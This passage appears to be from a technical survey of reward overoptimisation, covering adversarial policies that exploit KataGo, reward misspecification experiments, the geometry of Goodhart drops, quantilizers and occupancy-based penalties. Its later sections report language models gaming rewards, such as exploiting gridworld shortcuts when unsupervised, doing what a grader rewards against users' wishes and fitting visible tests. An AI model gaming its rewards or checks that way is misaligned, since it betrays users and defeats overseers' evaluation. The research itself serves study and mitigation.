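Husna and Müller (2025), in *Analysing KataGo*, found a pattern closer to overoptimisation in KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, which also follows AlphaZero's design. The test puzzles were endgames divided into many small, separate battles, whose values an exact solver can add up. In the hardest set, White moves first and can win by half a point, but often only one or two moves win.

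With 100 visits, KataGo's strong network solved about 74 percent of the 22 original problems and 77 percent of 22 equivalent versions. Husna and Müller doubled the number of visits ten times, to 102,400. A weaker network improved steadily, while the strong network improved at first and then got worse.

In one problem, KataGo chose a winning move after a small search but switched to a losing one after a longer search. It predicted a high chance of winning for both good and bad moves, so the search had almost no basis for choosing between them. Husna and Müller suggest that correct answers in such positions are due more to chance than to understanding. Each set has only 22 problems, so one problem changes the success rate by 4.5 percentage points, and the decline might partly be noise. Even so, it shows that more search doesn't reliably correct an evaluation that fails to separate winning moves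 from losing ones.

### Adversaries that beat KataGo

KataGo rarely loses ordinary games because of such errors, since its opponents don't know where to find them. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained opponents to find them. Each adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. During its search it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but had no access to the network's weights.

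The first adversary won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. It got KataGo to pass while the adversary was ahead under the computer rules for counting territory, and then passed too, which ended the game. After the researchers barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, the adversary lost all of its 1,000 games.

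A second adversary, trained against the protected version of KataGo, exploited a deeper weakness. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The adversary led KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group, then surrounded and captured it. For most of a typical game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent. That estimate often fell sharply only one move before the capture.

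The table shows how this adversary did against KataGo with the ban on passing removed.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo with 4,096 visits is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. The adversary, by contrast, loses to amateurs. Its method doesn't depend on a precise sequence of moves, and one of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the game records and won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online, without a computer's help.

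### New attacks on defended programs

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 percent of its self-play games from positions with ring-shaped groups. The new networks soon beat the original adversary. Wang and colleagues trained that adversary further, and it won 47 percent of games against a defended network that used 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences more thoroughly in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first was KataGo's own training on hand-made positions, which had by then continued for longer. The second was a nine-round arms race. In each round, KataGo trained partly on games against the latest adversary, and the adversary then trained against the improved KataGo. For the third, the researchers built a new Go program on a vision transformer, a different type of network from KataGo's convolutional one, in case the convolutional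 design caused the vulnerability. The table shows how newly trained adversaries did.

| Defence | Attack | Visits by the defended program | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions, to December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-made positions, to December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-made positions, to May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, final adversary of the arms race | 65,536 | 42% |
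| Nine rounds | Ring, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier board position. The other attacks vary the size of the ring or the stones inside it. People hardly notice these differences and can defend against all the versions about equally well.

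Each defence worked against the attacks it had trained on. In the arms race, KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95 percent of its games against the latest adversary. The separately trained adversary still found a new version of the ring, using less than 5 percent of the defended program's computing power. The program had learned from new data to counter the known exploit, but it had not learned the general rule. New labels in Atari similarly corrected only behaviour that the agent had already shown, although the Atari agents had no opponent searching for the next error after training stopped.

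The defences did increase the computing power needed for attacks, and the 4 percent result suggests that adversarial training combined with search can stop some of them. Tseng and colleagues propose training against many more attacks, but finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them. They also suggest letting the defended program keep learning while it is under attack, since every adversary here trained against a fixed program.

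### Goodhart's law or a lack of robustness

More search helped KataGo against the ring adversary, raising its win rate from 0 to 28 percent as the search grew to 10 million visits. KataGo's losses look like a Goodhart effect, because its predicted chance of winning was near the maximum when it was about to lose. But if its search were overoptimising the value network, more search should have made it lose more often. Limiting the search, the natural remedy for overoptimisation, would have made KataGo easier to beat.

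The adversary did most of the harmful optimising by steering the game towards positions that KataGo misjudged. The agent in the Doom simulator similarly steered towards states in which no fireballs appeared, but it was misled by its own proxy, while the adversary trained on real results and really won. *Embedded Agency* uses the term "adversarial Goodhart" for cases in which another agent exploits a proxy, and KataGo's losses fit that description.

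One could also treat success in self-play as a proxy for success against any opponent. Overoptimisation would then mean that further self-play made KataGo easier to exploit, which Wang and colleagues' results don't establish. The adversary trained against the latest network did well against a network from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training and poorly against a much earlier one, but a different version of the adversary had already learned to beat that early network. KataGo's weaknesses changed during training, and nothing indicates that it had fewer at the start.

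The losses are therefore better described as a failure of robustness than as overoptimisation by KataGo. Both problems begin with a learned evaluation that is accurate on familiar positions and badly wrong on a few others. A program that overoptimises finds these errors by itself, whereas an opponent had to look for KataGo's. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody exploited the ring during the years KataGo played against enthusiasts and professionals.

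### Indecision in won positions

A value network can also fail when its prediction is correct. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict the winning chances that Stockfish assigned to moves in 10 million games. The program plays the move with the highest predicted chance of winning, without looking ahead. It reached a rating of 2895 against people in fast online games, which is grandmaster level.

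The program sometimes failed to finish games it was clearly winning. Its training data sorted winning chances into 128 bands, each about 0.8 percentage points wide, and put every forced checkmate in the top band, so mate in two moves and mate in 20 had the same target. When several moves all had predictions near 100 percent, the program chose among them almost at random, and it kept no plan from one move to the next. It could play without making progress until the game was drawn, or even lose. If each extra move carries a 1 percent risk of a serious mistake, 50 extra moves carry a risk of about 39 percent. To address this, the researchers let Stockfish choose the move when all of the top five moves had predictions above 99 percent.

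The agent that waited on the ladder in Montezuma's Revenge had a similar problem. A high winning chance means the win is available, but a program that only tries to keep that chance high has no reason to take the win. Here, though, the optimisation pressure is too weak rather than too strong, because the proxy barely distinguishes between the moves the program must choose from.

KataGo's endgame results show a milder form of this. In 125 positions from the easier puzzles, where one kind of move was clearly the most valuable, KataGo with 100 visits kept the win 97.6 percent of the time but found the most valuable move only 85 percent. Husna and Müller think it looks for any win and has not learned the small differences between moves.

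Tablebase tests can miss the problem. Haque and colleagues counted every move that preserved a win as correct, so a program that shuffled its pieces back and forth could have a perfect record until chess's 50-move rule allowed the opponent to claim a draw. They propose measuring how often a program keeps the win but moves further from checkmate. Leela Chess Zero has an additional output that predicts how many moves are left in the game, which it can use to choose between winning moves.

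## River Raid and small grid worlds: how the loss grows with agent strength

The same reward may work for a weak agent but fail for a strong one. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested for this by training agents of different strengths on the same faulty rewards and recording the true return.

### Nine hand-written proxies

Pan and colleagues wrote all their proxies by hand, but the results still bear on learned reward models, because an agent sees only the reward values it receives, and a frozen reward model is as fixed as a written rule. Several proxies also gave too little weight to something that mattered, as the Atari reward model for Seaquest did with rescued divers. But a written rule usually has one or two simple faults, while a network can have many irregular ones. The researchers also put the faults in deliberately, so the share of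 their proxies that failed does not estimate how often learned rewards fail.

In the first of four tasks, the agent drives some of the cars in simulated traffic and should keep commutes short without accelerating sharply. In the second, it sets social distancing rules during a simulated COVID outbreak and has to balance health, economic and political costs. In the third, it plays River Raid, and in the fourth, it doses insulin for a simulated diabetic. The main measure of strength was the size of the agent's neural networks, which varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task.

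| Task | Fault in the proxy | True return fell as networks grew | Sudden change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Rewards speed instead of short commutes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near a merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Gives health costs too little weight | No | No |
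| COVID | Ignores political costs | Yes | Yes |
| River Raid | Penalises jerky movement too little | No | No |
| River Raid | Adds a penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Insulin | Measures health risk instead of treatment cost | Yes | No |

In five of the nine cases, larger networks earned more proxy reward and less true return. In four of those five, the true return dropped suddenly at a particular size, while the insulin agents got worse gradually. Larger insulin agents reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar, but the extra insulin cost more than the hospital visits it prevented.

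A larger network does not always make a better agent, so the researchers also varied agent strength in three other ways, each in one task. In the traffic task, they rounded the agent's acceleration to coarser or finer steps. Finer control left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the true return. In the COVID task, they improved the agent's observations by testing more of the population, which raised the proxy reward and slightly lowered the true return. In River Raid, they varied the length of training.

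### Longer training in River Raid

In River Raid, the player flies a jet over a river, steering sideways and firing missiles. According to Farama's documentation page *Riverraid*, the player earns points by destroying enemy objects and loses a jet by hitting an enemy or the river bank, or by running out of fuel.

Pan and colleagues describe the true return as scoring points while moving smoothly, but for the experiment on training time they describe it as staying alive for as many frames as possible while moving smoothly. The proxy rewards the same things but penalises jerky movement too little.

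Longer training at first raised both the proxy reward and the true return, and then the true return fell. A likely reason is that early in training, the agent can improve both rewards by not crashing. Once it survives for longer, more of the remaining gains may come from sharp turns, which the proxy penalises too little. Suppose 50 extra sharp turns let the agent survive long enough to earn another 100 points. If the true reward deducts 3 points per turn but the proxy deducts only 1, the change is worth 50 points under the proxy and −50 under the true reward.

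Larger networks, by contrast, did not lower the true return with this proxy or with the second River Raid proxy, which rewards the agent for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, a "pacifist run". For the second proxy, the true return is the game score. Although this proxy discourages shooting, larger networks steered better, survived much longer and collected points by passing checkpoints. Some of the agents, however, found a bug that held the plane in place at the start of a level while the game ran on, which kept it safe without firing a shot. A proxy can therefore have an exploit even if the true return does not trend downward as networks grow.

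### Why weak agents give no warning

In one of the traffic tasks, the agent's car has to merge onto a highway. The true return depends on the average commute time, but the proxy rewards average speed. Agents with small networks merged, while those with larger networks stopped the car on the ramp, because merging slows down the many cars already on the highway.

Suppose there are 19 cars on the highway and one on the ramp. If it merges, all 20 travel at 26 metres per second. If it stops, the other 19 travel at 30, and the average, including the stationary car, is 28.5. The second outcome scores higher on the proxy, although the car on the ramp never arrives.

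Pan and colleagues call such a sudden change a phase transition. Suppose a designer tests ten small networks and finds that both speed and commute times improve with size. A line fitted to those results predicts further improvement. But none of the ten networks stopped its car, so the results don't show how bad that behaviour is or how large a network must be to discover it. Testing more small networks would make the line more precise but the prediction no more reliable. With a gradual decline, like that of the insulin agents, the designer could at least see the true outcome start to worsen.

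A high correlation between the proxy and true rewards also gives little reassurance. The researchers compared the two rewards over 30 episodes, for agents early in training and at their highest proxy reward. The correlation was lower for the trained agents but usually still high, and it was negative only in the merging task where speed replaced commute time. A single agent's episodes differ partly through luck. In the COVID task, for example, a mild outbreak probably improves both rewards whatever the agent does, so the correlation can be high even if a different agent would have achieved a much higher true return.

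The true reward can also improve suddenly. In best-of-n experiments with language models, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) found cases where it stayed flat or fell as the number of candidates grew, then rose suddenly. A trend measured under weak optimisation can therefore mislead in either direction. Pan and colleagues conclude that extrapolating trends is not enough to ensure safety, and that designers also need ways to detect new behaviour before it becomes dominant.

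### Flagging bad policies by their actions

The same researchers set up a test for automatic detectors. A detector receives a trusted policy and an unknown one, and must judge whether the unknown policy is acceptable without seeing its true return. The researchers' own detectors measured how much the two policies' action probabilities differed.

Each detector's score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen bad policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing would score 50 percent. The detectors scored between about 45 and 89 percent, and different ones did best on different tasks. The test covered only traffic and COVID policies, so we don't know how well the detectors would work in River Raid.

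A policy can differ from the trusted one without being harmful. A much better policy would also choose different actions, as AlphaGo did with its unconventional move against Lee Sedol. If a designer added the detector's output to the training reward, the agent would optimise against the detector as well, so Pan and colleagues say the detector would have to withstand deliberate attack.

### Rewards as directions

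These experiments show that the true return falls, but not why it rises first. Karwowski and colleagues found a geometric explanation that applies to any game with a finite number of states and actions, whether the reward is written or learned.

A very small game shows the idea in two dimensions. The player starts in the left or right room with equal probability, then opens a red or blue door, which ends the game. Both blue doors are worth 0 points. The red door is worth 6 points in the left room and −2 in the right room. The proxy assigns the correct value to every door except the red one in the right room, which it scores at +2.

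A policy consists of two numbers, the probability x of opening the red door in the left room and the probability y of opening the red door in the right room. Each room comes up half the time, so

true return = 3x − y

proxy return = 3x + y

We can draw every policy as a point in a square, with x running from left to right and y from bottom to top. The true return rises fastest along an arrow that goes 3 units right for every unit down. The proxy's arrow goes 3 units right for every unit up. The angle θ between them satisfies

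cos θ = (3 × 3 − 1 × 1) / (√10 × √10) = 0.8

which makes θ about 37 degrees.

For larger games, Karwowski and colleagues write each reward as a vector with one number for each state-action pair. They project both vectors onto the directions in which policies' occupancy measures can differ, then take the angle between the projections. The projection removes differences that can't affect the choice of policy. For example, adding 10 points to both doors in the left room changes the reward but not the ranking of any two policies. The angle is a form of STARC distance, so potential-based shaping doesn't affect it either.

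### Why policies form a polytope

In a larger game, the point for each policy is its occupancy measure, F(s, a). For every state s′, these numbers must satisfy

sum over a of F(s′, a) = μ(s′) + γ × sum over s and a of P(s′ | s, a) F(s, a)

where μ(s′) is the probability of starting in s′, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of reaching s′ after taking action a in state s. In words, the discounted visits to a state equal its share of starts plus discounted arrivals from earlier states. None of the numbers can be negative.

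Every policy's occupancy measure satisfies these rules, and any set of numbers that satisfies them is the occupancy measure of some policy. Because the rules are a finite number of linear equations and inequalities, the occupancy measures form a polytope, a shape with flat sides and sharp corners. Each corner is the occupancy measure of a deterministic policy, which always takes the same action in the same state, and every other policy's occupancy measure is a weighted average of corners. The polytope for the two rooms is the square. A game with three states and two actions has a three-dimensional polytope and eight deterministic policies.

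The return is the sum of R(s, a) × F(s, a), so it is linear in F and has no local maxima or minima inside the polytope. An optimiser that moves in the direction of the proxy reward increases the proxy return at a constant rate until it reaches the polytope's boundary.

### Following the proxy along a wall

Suppose the player begins by choosing doors at random, which puts the policy at the centre of the square. The optimiser moves it right and slightly up. The two arrows are less than 90 degrees apart, so the true return rises too. The policy then reaches the right-hand wall, where the player always opens the red door in the left room. From there, the proxy can increase only if the policy moves up the wall, which means opening the red door in the right-hand room more often. Each step up the wall lowers the true return.

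| Policy | x | y | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the square | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Right-hand wall | 1 | 0.67 | 3.67 | 2.33 |
| Top right corner | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

For each additional point of proxy return, true return rises by 0.8 points before the wall and falls by 1 point after it. Someone who measured both returns only before the wall would see a straight line, with no sign that true return would later fall.

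Reaching a wall does not always cause a drop. If the red door on the right were worth +1 instead of −2, moving up the wall would increase both returns. According to Karwowski and colleagues, the true return can fall along a wall only if the angle between the two rewards is larger than the angle between the proxy's arrow and a line pointing straight into the wall, so a smaller angle between the rewards makes a drop less likely. In the square, these angles are 37 and 18 degrees, which meets the condition.

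In a game with more dimensions, the path can turn at many walls. The researchers prove that if the optimiser always takes the steepest way up, the proxy's gain per unit of distance never increases from one stretch to the next. As optimisation continues, the proxy's arrow points more directly into the walls, so drops in the true reward become more likely. They expect most training algorithms to roughly follow such a path.

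This account shows how a small difference in the reward can have a large effect. If the proxy assigned the red door on the right a value of −0.01, its best policy would never open that door, and the true return would be 3. If the value were +0.01, its best policy would always open the door, and the true return would be 2. The account does not directly explain the sudden changes with network size, however, because the true return changes gradually along the path.

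### How often the true return falls

Karwowski and colleagues tested the theory on four types of small decision problem:

- grid worlds of up to 14 by 14 squares
- grids of up to 9 by 9 squares with a cliff along one edge, where a player next to it may slip
- random problems with 2 to 512 states, in which each action leads to random next states
- branching trees, where the player repeatedly chooses between two paths.

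For each problem, the researchers drew a true reward and a second reward at random, then mixed the two in different proportions to make ten proxies. They calculated the policies directly from the rules of the problem, so poor exploration or a failed training run can't explain a drop in true reward. The policies were quite random at low optimisation pressure and close to the proxy's optimum at high pressure.

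To measure the drop, they rescaled the true return so that the worst possible policy had 0 and the best had 1. The normalised drop height is then

highest true return at any pressure − true return at maximum pressure

In the two-room game, true returns range from −1 to 3, so the fall from 2.33 to 2 has a normalised height of 0.33 / 4, or about 0.08. The researchers also tried four more complicated measures, such as one based on how strongly the true return rises with pressure before the peak and falls after it. The measures were all highly correlated, so they kept the simplest.

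A drop occurred in 19.3 percent of 30,400 cases, and small drops were much more common than large ones. The percentage depends on how the researchers chose the problems and proxies, so we can't use it to estimate how often an Atari agent would overoptimise.

Further tests on random problems agreed with the geometric account. The true reward dropped further when the angle between it and the proxy was larger, and it peaked later when the proxy was closer. But the correlation between the angle and the size of the drop was only 0.29, so the angle accounted for about 8 percent of the variation. Agents that gave more weight to later rewards had slightly larger drops. The number of states made no significant difference, so these tests give no reason to expect the problem to disappear in larger games.

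### When to stop

If the designer knows that the angle between the rewards is at most θ, there is a rule for stopping in time. Before each step, compare the proxy's gain with the distance that the occupancy measure would move, and stop if

gain in proxy return / distance moved < sin θ × length of the proxy's arrow

In the square, we can use ordinary distances. The proxy's arrow has length √10, about 3.16, and sin θ is 0.6, so the threshold is about 1.9. The proxy gains 3.16 per unit of distance on the way to the wall, which is above the threshold, so the optimiser continues. It would gain only 1 along the wall, so the optimiser stops when it reaches the wall, with a true return of 2.33.

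The rule works because a step falls below the threshold exactly when it would lower the return under at least one reward within the angle θ. Karwowski and colleagues prove that stopping there prevents a drop under every reward within that angle. If the proxy's gain per unit of distance never increases, the rule also picks the policy on the path with the best worst-case return. In their experiments, they calculated the angle from the true reward, and the rule prevented every drop.

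The guarantee fails if the bound on the angle is too small. A designer who believed that the two-room rewards were at most 15 degrees apart would use a threshold of 0.82, and the optimiser would continue up the wall to the corner. In the worst case, the rule then allows as large a drop as ordinary optimisation. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from the learning method and the amount of data, or from occasional, laborious checks of the true reward. Either would be difficult for the Atari reward models, whose labels covered less than 1 percent of play. In a large game, the occupancy measure must also be estimated from sample episodes, which is noisy and takes a lot of computation.

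The stopping rule can reduce the true return even when the bound is correct. Suppose the red door on the right is really worth +6, so the true return is 3x + 3y. This reward is 27 degrees from the proxy, within the 37-degree bound. The rule still stops at the wall, where the true return is 5, although continuing to the corner would have given 6.

The table shows the percentage of true return that early stopping lost under one of the two ways of applying optimisation pressure. The other way gave similar results.

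| Type of problem | Average loss | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 10% | 0.1% |
| Tree | 21% | 9% |
| Grid world, random rewards | 31% | 22% |
| Grid world with a penalty-free path | 41% | 37% |
| Cliff | 44% | 42% |

Early stopping sometimes increased true return by avoiding a large drop. For the cases where ordinary optimisation caused a drop, Karwowski and colleagues fitted a line relating the gain from early stopping to the size of the drop. On average, early stopping increased true return only when the drop it prevented was larger than about 0.21 of the full range, though individual results varied widely around the line. The researchers recommend early stopping mainly where avoiding a drop is essential.

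The designer can also use a stopping point as a cue to learn more about the true reward. The designer obtains a better proxy with a smaller bound on the angle, then continues optimising until the new threshold. The researchers prove that this process ends at the best policy for the true reward if the bounds shrink towards zero. It resembles online labelling, except that the geometry determines when to ask for more information.

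### Stronger agents since 2022

Later work supports the idea that more training on a faulty reward makes an agent pursue it more, but not that more capable agents always lose more true return.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned the AI Safety Gridworlds into text and trained language models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on them. Before training, the models did badly on both the visible reward and the hidden measure of true return, without the gap that appeared later. In the boat race, models of every size learned to shuffle back and forth over one arrow tile. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter models earned about 22 points of visible reward in 50 steps but close to 0 on the hidden measure. Circling the track earns about the same visible reward, so once the models had learned to shuffle, training did little to push them away from it.

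The larger model did somewhat better in another grid world, Absent Supervisor, where the agent should avoid a shortcut even when nobody is there to punish it. In two of three runs, the 7-billion-parameter model ended with a visible reward of about 25 points and a true return of about 10. The 14-billion-parameter model reached about 40 and 25 but still took the shortcut, although its training stopped before it had fully converged. A longer memory, more detailed credit for individual steps and prompts that encouraged exploration did not remove the exploit.

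Language models provide similar evidence outside games. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found that OpenAI's o3, over one training run, increasingly did what it believed its grader rewarded, even against the wishes of users or developers. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports that larger models trained on proxy rewards began to reason explicitly about the proxy and how to satisfy it.

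However, *SpecBench* (2026) found the opposite trend across coding models. Nearly all of them did well on the visible tests, but stronger models did better on the hidden tests, so the gap between their two scores was smaller, though never zero. A strong model can pass the visible tests by writing good software, whereas a weaker one may have to rely on code that fits only those tests. The boat race had a similar exception. Without any training on the task, GPT-5-mini fell into the shuffling loop, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a large reasoning model, completed laps although nobody had told it the goal.

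The loss depends on the kind of error in the reward as well as the strength of the agent. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) compared several faulty automatic graders with an exact measure of the true reward over 15 training runs. With one type of fault, the gap between the grader's score (the proxy reward) and the true reward widened from the first steps onward. Random errors made the grader too pessimistic, so the trained model was better than its proxy reward suggested.

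## Limiting the agent and correcting the reward

Most remedies act on either the agent or the reward. Early stopping limits how far the agent optimises but leaves its reward faulty, while online labelling corrects the reward without limiting the agent. Researchers have tested several other remedies of both kinds on the same small game, in which a robot waters tomatoes.

### Sampling from a trusted policy

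A quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, picks at random among actions with high proxy reward instead of always taking the highest. It uses a trusted policy, such as one that imitates human players, and a fraction q. It ranks the trusted policy's actions by proxy reward and keeps the top ones that together make up a fraction q of that policy's choices. It then samples one of these with the same relative probabilities as the trusted policy. It copies the trusted policy when q = 1 and is close to an ordinary optimiser when q is very small.

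Let P(x) be the probability that the trusted policy takes action x. Following the definition in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the quantilizer's probability is

Q(x) = P(x) / q above the cut-off, and 0 below it

while actions exactly at the cut-off share whatever probability is left. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. If c(x) is the harm that action x does, and is never negative, then

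sum of Q(x) c(x) ≤ sum of [P(x) / q] c(x) = (1/q) × sum of P(x) c(x)

The expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the trusted policy's. The designer doesn't need to know which actions are harmful, and the bound holds even if the most harmful actions have the highest proxy reward.

The earlier example of a rare exploit shows the trade-off. One candidate in 1,000 had a proxy reward of 10 and a true quality of −5, and the others had ordinary noise. If the trusted policy picks candidates at random, a quantilizer behaves as follows.

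| q | Chance of the exploit | Expected true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.0 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 1.2 |
| 0.03 | 3.3% | 1.4 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 1.2 |
| 0.001 | 100% | −5.0 |

A designer who has never seen the exploit can't tell that the best value of q is about 0.03. But if they know the trusted policy's expected harm is at most 0.005 points, setting q to 0.01 limits the agent's expected harm to 0.5 points.

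The bound weakens quickly if the quantilizer chooses each move separately. With q = 0.5, a sequence of ten moves can become 1,024 (2¹⁰) times as likely as under the trusted policy. The quantilizer has to choose among complete plans or policies to keep the factor at 1/q for the whole game.

*Embedded Agency* compares the method to taking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. The choice is very likely safe even if nobody has checked the apples. The paper also raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from. In games, recordings of human play are an obvious source, but they include people's bad habits. If the players do something harmful in 5 percent of games and the proxy ranks those games highest, a quantilizer with q = 0.05 does it every time. This is within the bound, which allows up to 20 times the players' own rate.

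Ryan Carey's *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (2019) tested quantilization on modified versions of three tasks, including the Atari game Video Pinball, and found that it did better than the baselines on all three. According to Carey's analysis, quantilization has the best guarantee when the demonstrations are reasonably good and the proxy overestimates performance. If the proxy underestimates performance, either plain imitation or full optimisation has a better guarantee.

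The drawback is that the agent rarely takes an action the trusted policy rarely takes, however good the action is. If human players would choose a move like AlphaGo's against Lee Sedol once in 10,000 positions, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would choose it at most once in 100. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says such limits are unlikely to be worthwhile, because they restrict the agent's planning everywhere, including where the reward is right. An agent that relaxed the limit as it learned more might lose less performance, but *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) leaves open how a quantilizing agent could adjust its threshold this way.

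### Correlation under a reference policy

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) use what the designer knows about the quality of the proxy, which a quantilizer does not. They call a proxy r-correlated if the proxy reward and the true reward have a positive correlation r over the state-action pairs that a reference policy visits. They define reward hacking as occurring when a policy optimised for such a proxy has a lower true return than the reference policy.

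The definition excludes rewards that nobody would have chosen as a proxy, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. It also sets the threshold for hacking at the reference policy's true return, so an agent whose true return has fallen from its peak but is still above that level has suffered a Goodhart drop without hacking the reward in this sense. The definition allows the proxy and true rewards to differ by any amount in situations the reference policy never reaches, whereas under the theorems of Skalse and colleagues nearly every imperfect proxy is hackable.

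The tomato-watering game, like the boat race, comes from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017). Its true reward depends on how many plants the robot has watered. The proxy also rewards the robot for standing in a sprinkler, from which all the tomatoes appear to be watered. A reference policy that mostly tends the plants seldom stands there, so the two rewards are correlated over its behaviour. An agent trained on the proxy goes to the sprinkler, where the rewards are no longer correlated.

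### A lower bound on the true return

We can work out how much true return the proxy guarantees. First put both rewards on the same scale by subtracting their average under the reference policy and dividing by their standard deviation under it. Call the results T for the true reward and S for the proxy. Under the reference policy, both have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is r. The difference

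E = S − rT

then has mean 0 and variance 1 − 2r² + r² = 1 − r².

Let μ be the new policy's occupancy measure and μ₀ the reference policy's, each scaled to sum to 1. Because E averages 0 under μ₀, its average under μ is

sum of (μ − μ₀) E = sum of [√μ₀ E] × [(μ − μ₀) / √μ₀]

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, a sum of products like this is at most the square root of the two sums of squares multiplied together. The first sum of squares is the variance of E, 1 − r². The other is the chi-squared divergence,

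χ² = sum of (μ − μ₀)² / μ₀

which measures how far the new policy's visits have moved from the reference policy's. If G is the average of S under the new policy, meaning its gain in proxy return, it follows that

gain in true return ≥ [G − √((1 − r²) χ²)] / r

with both gains in standard deviations. Suppose r is 0.8, χ² is 1 and the proxy return has risen by 0.9. The true return has then risen by at least (0.9 − 0.6) / 0.8, or about 0.38. If the proxy return has risen by only 0.5, the bound is −0.13 and guarantees no improvement.

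A worse proxy lowers the maximum guaranteed gain, even though the formula divides by r. G can never exceed √χ², so the guaranteed gain is at most 0.5 × √χ² when r is 0.8 and 0.15 × √χ² when r is 0.3.

Laidlaw and colleagues train the agent to maximise its proxy return minus a penalty of λ√χ², where λ is √(1 − r²) times the proxy's standard deviation. The bound is 0 for the reference policy, so a policy that actually maximises the bound can't do worse than the reference policy. But it may not do better either. For every r between 0 and 1, they construct a game in which some policy improves both returns, but no policy brings the bound above 0.

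The guarantee also requires the designer to use the correct value of r. In the example with a proxy gain of 0.9, a designer who believed r was 0.95 would calculate a guaranteed gain of 0.62. But if r were really 0.3, the true return could be lower than the reference policy's.

### Why a penalty on actions can miss the change

The usual KL penalty compares the probabilities of actions in each state the agent visits. It is easy to calculate, but it doesn't measure how much a few different actions can change where the agent ends up.

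Suppose a game lasts 1,000 steps and begins with a choice between two rooms. The reference policy enters the bad room in 1 percent of games. A new policy always enters it but otherwise behaves the same. The KL divergence between their action probabilities is log 100, or 4.6 nats, on the first step and 0 on every later step. The average is only 0.0046 nats per step, even though the new policy spends every game in the bad room and the reference policy spends only 1 percent of games there.

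If we compare the occupancy measures instead, the KL divergence is 4.6 and the chi-squared divergence is 1/0.01 − 1 = 99. The chi-squared divergence is much more sensitive to situations rare under the reference policy. The heavy-tailed exploit with a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats has a chi-squared divergence of about 100,000.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for almost any penalty based on differences in action probabilities, there is a game in which a policy improves the penalised proxy return while its true return falls below the reference policy's. Language models that write a single answer are an exception. Each answer counts as one action and doesn't affect which prompt comes next, so the two kinds of penalty are the same. This may be why the usual action penalty works reasonably well for these models.

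The occupancy penalty is harder to apply because nobody can calculate the occupancy measure of a large game exactly. So the method trains another network, a discriminator, to tell the agent's moves from the reference policy's. The higher the probability it assigns to a move being the agent's, the larger the penalty on that move.

The table shows the median true return in the tomato game over five training runs.

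| Training | True return |
|---|---|
| Reference policy | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | 2.35 |
| Proxy, KL penalty on actions | 6.33 |
| Proxy, chi-squared penalty on actions | 6.24 |
| Proxy, KL penalty on occupancy | 6.86 |
| Proxy, chi-squared penalty on occupancy | 9.17 |
| True reward, no penalty | 8.54 |

Every penalty prevented reward hacking, but only the chi-squared penalty on occupancy greatly improved on the reference policy. Training with this penalty even did better than training on the true reward, perhaps because the reference policy led the agent to good behaviour it would otherwise have been slow to find.

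The results in an insulin simulator resemble the two-room example. A policy that gave slightly less insulin each time stayed close to the reference policy in its actions but let the patient's glucose drift far outside the healthy range. The best penalty on actions gave a true return of −73,400, slightly worse than the reference policy's −72,600, while the chi-squared penalty on occupancy gave −47,600.

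These figures are for the best strength of each kind of penalty, which the researchers found by looking at the true return. A designer without access to the true return would have to rely on the formula for λ, which was a poor guide in the tomato game.

### Preparing for the worst reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, keep the correlation assumption but replace the bound with an exact worst case. They consider every reward that has correlation r with the proxy under the reference policy, and train the agent to do as well as possible under the least favourable one.

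On the standardised scale, any such reward is r times the proxy plus √(1 − r²) times a part that is uncorrelated with the proxy. In the worst case, this second part is low wherever the agent has increased its visits in ways that don't raise the proxy reward. The gain in true return is then

worst-case gain = r G − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − G²)

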